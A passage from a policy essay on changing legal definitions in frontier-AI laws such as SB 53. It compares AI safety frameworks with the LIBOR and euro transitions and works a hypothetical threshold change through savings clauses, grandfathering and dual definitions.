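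Rewording a framework is less likely to excuse past breaches. If the developer had ignored its own framework in February, amending it in March should not cancel the penalty, because the duty to follow the framework comes from the statute, which the company can't amend. The wartime price-control case supports this.

Promises about the future have much less protection. If the framework had promised yearly retests of every released model, the developer could delete that promise, publish its reasons and stop testing. Customers who chose the model because of the retests could not sue under SB 53, which only the Attorney General can enforce. The ban on false statements wouldn't help them much, because a promise the developer meant to keep was not false when it was made.

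The rules on modification also apply only to the framework that the statute requires. Anthropic wrote a separate document to meet that requirement, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as largely an evolution of its existing practices. In a footnote to the scaling policy, the company explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" there in its plain sense, for risks such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and that it deals with SB 53's definition elsewhere. The company therefore uses the same phrase in two senses, and it could probably reword the research threshold in July without having to give California a justification. The statute's broader ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could still apply to claims in the voluntary policy.

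Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised this arrangement. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Thezvi, reproduces the charge that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and that the weaker framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Companies have an ordinary reason to keep the documents separate, since they can promise more in a voluntary policy if a mistake won't cost them $1 million. But the separation also makes the more ambitious promises easier to change than the others.

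### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement on 28 May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the framework was expressly designed to align with the California, New York and Illinois laws and appeared on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) named California's law and the EU's code of practice as examples of the requirements it had in mind. One document can serve all three states as long as their definitions remain this similar.

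OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The last overlaps with the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed from its voluntary framework 13 months earlier. OpenAI probably added harmful manipulation because the EU's code asks signatories of its safety chapter to assess it. The new framework also has a section on how OpenAI updates it and approves changes.

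The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Under SB 53, if OpenAI deleted the manipulation tier from its governance framework, it would have to consider whether the change was material and, if so, publish a justification within 30 days. No such law existed when it deleted persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. If it removed another category from the Preparedness Framework today and left the governance framework unchanged, it could argue that SB 53 did not require an explanation.

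## Writing a new definition that keeps earlier duties in force

Lawmakers in fields other than AI have replaced terms used in existing contracts while keeping those contracts in force. In June 2023 banks stopped setting the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), which had governed interest on loans, bonds and mortgages around the world. In 1999 eleven countries adopted the euro while people still owed debts, rents and wages in the old currencies. In both cases, short clauses preserved the old obligations, and a drafter could adapt those clauses for an AI law.

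### How loans survived the end of LIBOR

LIBOR was meant to reflect the interest rate large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. A panel of banks submitted figures every working day, and an administrator used them to calculate rates for loans of different lengths. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks did far less of this borrowing, and investigators caught several of them manipulating the figures. The Federal Reserve estimated in the Federal Register (2023) that contracts worth more than $200 trillion used LIBOR. British regulators signalled in 2017 that the rate would end, but some contracts would outlast it and had no workable substitute rate.

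Congress dealt with those contracts in the LIBOR Act of March 2022. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR)*, treats contracts differently depending on what the parties had agreed:

- If the contract named a usable substitute, such as the prime rate that banks charge their best customers, the Act left it alone.
- If the contract let someone choose a substitute, that person could choose the official replacement. If they chose nothing in time, the Act imposed it.
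- If the contract did neither, the official replacement applied automatically.

The replacement uses the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government debt. SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR because it includes almost no risk that a bank will fail to repay. Lenders would have lost money if Congress had swapped one rate for the other, so the Act adds a fixed spread to SOFR. The IRS's *Additional Guidance on the Transition From Interbank Offer Rates* (2023) explains that each spread is based on the median gap between the two rates over five years.

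| LIBOR period | Spread added to SOFR (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Overnight | 0.00644 |
| One month | 0.11448 |
| Three months | 0.26161 |
| Six months | 0.42826 |
| Twelve months | 0.71513 |

Suppose a company owes $10 million at three-month LIBOR plus a margin of 2 per cent. If the lender counts a year as 360 days, the company's interest for 90 days is:

interest = $10 million × (reference rate + spread + margin) × 90/360

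The last three-month LIBOR was 5.54543 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Libor Rates Set for Last Time, Closing Books on Five-Decade Run* (2023). The table assumes a three-month SOFR of 5.27 per cent. It also includes a version of the loan that falls back to the prime rate, with the margin reduced to 1 per cent. The prime rate was 8.25 per cent, according to the Association for Financial Professionals' *The Final Days of LIBOR as We Know It*.

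| Basis | Total yearly rate | Interest for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | 7.54543% | $188,636 |
| SOFR with the spread | 7.53161% | $188,290 |
| SOFR without the spread | 7.27% | $181,750 |
| Prime rate | 9.25% | $231,250 |

The spread reduces the lender's quarterly loss from almost $7,000 to $346. Because the spread is a historical median, it rarely matches the actual gap on a given day, and Chatham Financial's *What happens now to LIBOR loans and hedges?* (2023) warned that the switch might not be neutral. For consumer loans, Congress softened any jump by moving the spread linearly over one year from the actual gap on the last day to the fixed figure. If the actual gap had been 0.20, a three-month consumer loan would have had a spread of about 0.23 after six months.

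Even with a correct replacement rate, people could still have used the change as an excuse to escape a bad bargain. The Act's continuity clause, *Continuity of contract and safe harbor* in the U.S. Code, prevents that. Switching to the official replacement does not excuse anyone from performing a contract, count as a breach, void the contract or let one party end it alone. The clause also declares the new rate a "commercially substantial equivalent" of LIBOR and protects people who use it from lawsuits over that choice. They must still correct earlier errors, so a lender that had miscalculated interest in 2022 could not use the switch to avoid fixing the mistake.

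LIBOR, the old rate, also kept some effect after it ended. According to minutes from July 2023, the committee of private firms that guided the American transition heard that most large corporate loans would keep using LIBOR until their next reset date, usually one or three months later (ARRC, 2023). Foreign banks that used the published rate and whose tax year included 30 June had to use LIBOR for the first part of the year and SOFR for the rest.

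The transition went well, and only a few companies ran out of time to amend their loans, according to ICMA's *External minutes from LIBOR TA meeting* (2023). The main losers were borrowers whose contracts named the prime rate as the fallback. WilmerHale's *LIBOR Fallback to Prime May Increase Corporate Loan Costs* (2023) cites an estimate that about 8 per cent of leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt) could have switched to prime without action. In the example, the switch would cost the borrower about $43,000 more each quarter. Congress respected what the parties had written, even though many of them had probably expected the fallback to last only a few days.

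### The euro and continuity of contracts

The euro's continuity clause is shorter and covers more. Under Article 3 of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1103/97* (1997), unless the parties agree otherwise, introducing the euro does not alter any term of a legal instrument, excuse performance, or let one party change or end the instrument alone. "Legal instrument" includes contracts, statutes, court decisions and administrative acts.

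Schäfer (2006), in *The Legal Framework for the Enlargement of the Euro Area*, describes Article 3 as mainly declaratory, because the member states' laws already kept contracts in force. It was still useful as a clear signal not to challenge existing contracts because of the euro. In an American state where repealing a statute can end a pending suit, a similar clause would do more than confirm existing law.

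One euro equalled 1.95583 German marks, so a debt of 1,000 marks became €511.29. The regulation prohibited rounding the conversion rate, but people still disagreed about which amounts to round. A German phone company charged 0.05 marks a minute, or about €0.02556. Rounding that to €0.03 raised the cost of 1,000 minutes by 17 per cent, from €25.56 to €30. In 2004 the Court of Justice held that the regulation did not require companies to round such tariffs, and that they could do so only if rounding respected the continuity of contracts and kept the changeover neutral.

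Some contracts stated amounts in "ECU", the name of an official basket of European currencies, without defining the term. The regulation presumed that the parties meant the official ECU, which it converted into euros at one to one, but a party could rebut this by showing that the parties had intended something else. A similar presumption would suit contracts that borrow "frontier model" from a statute.

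### Why a spread can't correct an AI definition

LIBOR and SOFR are both percentages, so a legislature can approximate one by adding a number to the other. It can't make a similar adjustment for a model that drops out of the definition of "frontier model", because the definition only determines whether a model is covered.

Redefining a term in AI regulation is like converting a debt into euros only when the unit changes and nothing else does. If a legislature rewrote 10^26 operations as "100 septillion operations", every model would keep its status. Raising the threshold to 10^27 is more like reducing the debt, because models between the two thresholds would lose their status.

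Switching from compute to capability is even harder, because the two can rank models differently. In the earlier five-model example, Model B used more compute than Model D but scored lower on the dangerous-capability test. Any formula that gives a higher score to models that used more compute will put B above D, so it can't reproduce the test results.

A slightly wrong LIBOR spread costs one party a few hundred dollars, but a slightly wrong AI definition can add or remove all of a developer's duties for a model. Congress also wanted to leave borrowers and lenders in roughly the same financial position, whereas a legislature that raises a compute threshold usually wants some developers to have fewer duties. The legislature has to decide which of those developers' existing duties should survive, and it can't use a formula to do so.

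Drafters of AI rules can still use the other parts of these laws. The LIBOR Act and the euro regulation specify when the new term applies, provide a default for contracts that don't address the change, let the parties agree otherwise, and stop anyone from using the change as a reason to abandon a contract.

### Safeguards for updating a definition

Transitional wording protects earlier duties after someone has decided to change a definition. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of LawAI, commenting in their own capacity on California's draft policy report, recommended safeguards for the decision itself. They identified three obstacles to giving anyone the power to update definitions: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond its original subject, and agencies may lack the necessary knowledge.

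A purpose clause addresses the fear that the regulator will overreach. Arnold and Bernardo suggest limiting updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm, and directing the regulator to "exclude models that Regulator Y confidently believes pose little or no material risk". The "or" in the first test needs care, because the most advanced models and the most dangerous ones may call for different thresholds. A legislature that wants to prevent catastrophes would do better to mention only the harm.

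A purpose clause is also more useful to whoever updates a definition than to a court, because judges can understand a law's purpose and still follow its definition. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article about legal rules whose measurable terms stop serving their purpose, recommends such clauses but describes a case that suggests their limits. In 1992 Congress passed a law requiring makers of digital recorders to pay royalties on them. Its definition of a "digital musical recording" excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of an early mp3 player, a federal appeals court ruled that the device fell outside the law, while acknowledging that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

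Arnold and Bernardo also want the law to specify the data, criteria and public input that whoever makes an update must consider. For a compute threshold, the data might include test results for models just above and below it. Criteria make an update easier to predict, and easier to challenge if the regulator ignores the evidence.

Fixed review dates let companies plan and force someone to look at a definition that has stopped working. The article on misspecification describes a gap that stayed open for years. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union soon developed missiles that entered an orbital path but would strike before completing a full circle, so they did not count as "in orbit". The Soviets did not agree to ban these missiles until 1979. A review every two years would have put the problem on the agenda, though it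 would not have guaranteed an earlier agreement.

The remaining safeguards are a competent updater with access to experts, enough capacity to make urgent changes between reviews, and adequate notice with a chance to comment. Capacity is easy to neglect because lawmakers can set a two-year deadline without funding the expensive staff needed to test models. Full notice would delay urgent changes, so the law could require it for routine updates and allow a shorter period if the regulator publishes evidence of a serious danger.

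These safeguards make a good update more likely, but they don't determine what happens to a developer's unpaid penalty when the update takes effect.

### Raising a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27

A hypothetical American state has a Frontier Model Safety Act that defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can sue for civil penalties, and employees can sue if a developer punishes them for reporting a danger. The state follows California's default rule, under which repealing a statute can end a suit that rests only on that statute.

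In January 2028 the legislature raises the threshold to 10^27, with effect from 1 July. It does so because tests have found that most models between the two thresholds pose little risk. One developer has a single model, trained with 3×10^26 operations, and five existing commitments:

- **Framework.** In January 2027 it promised to retest the model every six months and keep the results for five years.
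- **Unreported incident.** On 10 March 2028 it discovered a serious incident. It should have reported it by 25 March but never did.
- **Pending penalty.** In April 2028 the attorney general sued it for $600,000 for publishing a release report three months late. The trial is due in November.
- **Whistleblower.** In May 2028 it dismissed an engineer who had warned the attorney general about a danger. She has not yet sued.
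- **Customer contract.** Until February 2030 it must send a hospital group quarterly test results for every "frontier model as defined in the Frontier Model Safety Act".

#### No transitional wording

If the bill only replaces one number with another, the developer's duty to follow its framework ends on 1 July. The developer can then cancel the next retest, and it can delete the old results unless another law requires it to keep them as evidence for the pending suit.

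The attorney general will probably lose the $600,000 case, because no court has issued a final judgment and the statute no longer covers the defendant. A new suit over the March incident would face the same objection. The engineer has a slightly better chance if she can also sue under general employment law, which the amendment doesn't change. If she can sue only under the Act, her claim may fail too.

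The hospital group will say its contract kept the old definition, and the developer will say the contract follows the new one. The legislature only wanted to spare developers of low-risk models future paperwork, but it may also have cancelled a penalty, hidden an incident and started a contract dispute.

#### A savings clause

The legislature could avoid most of this by adding four provisions:

> The new definition applies from 1 July 2028. The earlier definition continues to apply to anything a person did or failed to do before that date. The change does not affect any right, liability or penalty that arose before that date, or any related investigation or proceeding, whenever that investigation or proceeding begins. A developer must still make any report that was due before that date, and must keep, until the original retention period ends, any record that it had to keep on 30 June 2028.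 An employer must not retaliate against an employee for reporting something that happened before that date, whenever the retaliation takes place.

Under the second provision, the $600,000 penalty case continues, the attorney general can sue over the March incident, and the engineer can bring her claim after 1 July. The words "whenever it begins" matter because a clause that saved only pending proceedings would protect the penalty case but not the other two.

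The third provision covers continuing duties. If the developer were only penalized for the unreported incident, the state still wouldn't learn what happened, so the provision also requires the report. The developer must keep the test results until their five years are up but can stop retesting. A vaguer clause preserving "all duties that arose before 1 July" would leave the parties to argue about whether the duty to retest in December arose when the developer published its framework or only in December.

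The fourth provision protects employees who are punished after the change for reporting an incident that happened before it. Suppose another engineer tells the attorney general in August about the March incident, and the developer dismisses her in September. The developer was covered at the time of the incident but no longer covered when it dismissed her, so an ordinary savings clause might not protect her. Employees would then have good reason to keep quiet about the breaches that the legislature wanted to keep punishable.

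The hospital group's contract needs its own provision, modelled on the LIBOR Act and the euro regulation:

> 5. If a contract made before 1 July 2028 adopts this Act's definition of "frontier model", the parties are presumed to have meant the definition in force when they made the contract. The change in definition does not excuse performance or allow one party to end the contract.

The hospital group will therefore keep receiving test results, unless the developer can show that the parties meant the definition to change with the law. The opposite presumption would suit contracts in which a customer only wants its supplier to comply with current law. The legislature should state which presumption it has chosen before the parties start spending money on the question.

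#### Grandfathering

Grandfathering usually protects existing products from stricter rules, as Article 111 of the EU AI Act does. When a legislature relaxes a rule, the same technique can keep existing products under the stricter one:

> A model that was a frontier model on 30 June 2028, and any later version of it, remains a frontier model until 30 June 2031.

The developer must now keep retesting the model and reporting new incidents for three more years. The hospital group keeps its test results for this model on either reading of the contract, because the model still meets the statutory definition. The penalty case and the other claims should also survive, since the legislature has not released this developer from anything. But if any of them is still unresolved in July 2031, the original problem would return, so the bill also needs the savings clause.

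The words "any later version" reverse the usual treatment of modifications. Under Article 111, a significant change to a system ends its exemption, which discourages companies from making such changes. Here, if a significant change ended the model's duties, the developer would have a reason to make one in July 2028 and call the result a new model.

A clause that lasted "until the developer withdraws the model" might never expire if people could download the model and keep running it themselves. But with any end date, equally capable models will be treated differently until then. If a competitor trains an equally capable model with 3×10^26 operations in August 2028, the competitor will owe none of the duties that apply to the older model.

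#### Both definitions for a year

The legislature could instead keep both definitions in force until 30 June 2029 and cover any model that meets either one. For this amendment, the combined rule would cover the same models as the old one, because every model above 10^27 is also above 10^26, so it would only postpone the change by a year.

The delay may still be worthwhile because the attorney general's November trial can take place under the old law, the hospital group can renegotiate its contract, and the regulator can publish incident counts under both thresholds. Covering models that meet *either* definition is essential. During the euro's transition, people could choose either unit because a debt had the same value in both. But if developers could choose between thresholds, every developer with a model between 10^26 and 10^27 would immediately choose the higher one.

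| Commitment | No transitional wording | Savings clause | Grandfathering for three years | Both definitions for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Duty ends | Records stay, retests end | Continues to June 2031 | Continues to June 2029 |
| Unreported incident | Penalty probably lost | Report and penalty still due | Penalty probably still due | Safe until July 2029 |
| Pending penalty | Suit probably ends | Suit continues | Suit probably continues | Safe if final by July 2029 |
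| Whistleblower's claim | Doubtful | Continues | Probably continues | Safe if final by July 2029 |
| Customer contract | Parties dispute it | Continues, with provision 5 | Continues for this model | Continues, then disputed |

Only the savings clause permanently protects the three claims about past conduct. Whether to add grandfathering depends on why the legislature raised the threshold. If models between 10^26 and 10^27 are low-risk, three more years of retests would serve little purpose. If the legislature mainly wanted to reduce the number of new models the regulator must supervise, it would make more sense to keep the duties for older models that people still use.

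### Switching from compute to a capability test

Now suppose the legislature replaces the 10^26 threshold with a score of 80 or more on an official test of dangerous capability. The developer's model scores 70, so the definition no longer covers it. Another company's model, trained with only 8×10^25 operations, scores 85 and is now covered.

The savings clause needs no changes, because it depends on dates and events, not on how the law measures a model. For the March incident, a court only has to determine whether the model had used more than 10^26 operations, not what it would have scored at the time on a test that may not yet have existed.

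Grandfathering can keep the 3×10^26 model under the law, but the model that the new definition covers for the first time needs different treatment. If the legislature exempted that model because it was already on the market, the new test would not cover the kind of model it was written to cover. The company needs time to write a framework, perhaps six months, but not a permanent exemption. It should owe no penalty for incidents it had no duty to report before the change.

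Keeping both definitions for a year covers both the model with high compute and the model with the high score, whereas either definition alone would miss one of them. The regulator can also compare the results before relying entirely on the new test.

Unlike a new compute threshold, a switch to test scores would leave untested models without a clear status unless the law provides for them. Every developer with good records knows its training compute on 1 July, but some models may not have a test score for months. The law can keep every model above 10^26 covered until an approved tester finds that it scores below 80, much as SB 1047 would have kept its original threshold until an agency set another. This gives developers a reason to get their models tested quickly.

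A model's score can also rise after users discover a better way of prompting it, for example from 78 in July to 83 in October. The law has to specify whether the model then becomes a frontier model, and the developer's duties should start only once the developer knows or ought to know about the higher score. Arnold and Bernardo recommend keeping a compute threshold as a first filter alongside capability tests.

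### What the protections cost

Running two systems at once is expensive. During the euro's three-year transition, banks had to convert incoming payments into whichever unit the recipient's account used. Schäfer reports that many institutions in countries due to join later did not want to invest in systems that could handle both currencies. The EU therefore let those countries adopt the euro and its notes and coins on the same day. But a sudden change is difficult too. In a 2004 study of 2,402 small and medium-sized firms, changeover tasks typically took between six months and two years, and some firms struggled considerably even with the long transition.

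An AI developer could face similar duplication. Suppose the company in the example trains a new model with 2×10^27 operations in 2029, while its older model is still grandfathered, and the legislature shortens the reporting deadline for new models from 15 days to three. If agents running on both models cause an incident together, the developer has two deadlines for the same event. It will sensibly follow the shorter one, but the regulator still needs staff who understand both sets of rules. A savings clause is less of a burden because the work shrinks as old cases close.

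Old rules can also stay fixed while everything around them improves. The LIBOR Act preserved fallbacks to the prime rate, and borrowers who wanted to escape them had to renegotiate. WilmerHale points out that changing the interest rate on a loan from several lenders generally required every lender's consent. The hospital group's contract could instead become too broad. If models above 10^26 become common by 2030, the developer will owe quarterly results for many ordinary models that neither party had in mind. Provision 5 allows the parties to agree otherwise, but the hospital group may demand something in return.

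Legislators can limit this by giving each preserved duty an end date and saying whether later improvements, such as a better reporting form, apply to grandfathered models. The dates then become contested. Under the three-year clause, a developer about to finish a 3×10^26 training run in June 2028 could avoid the old duties by waiting until July to finish.

Lobbyists can also target the savings clause. The developer facing the $600,000 penalty would gain more from deleting two sentences than from winning most arguments about the right threshold, and few legislators would notice the deletion. If the cut-off for grandfathering is the day the bill was introduced, a company can't change its release date to avoid it once the bill is public. A general savings statute, like Britain's, goes further by preserving past liabilities by default, so a company that wants to escape a penalty has to ask the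 legislature to write an exemption into the bill.
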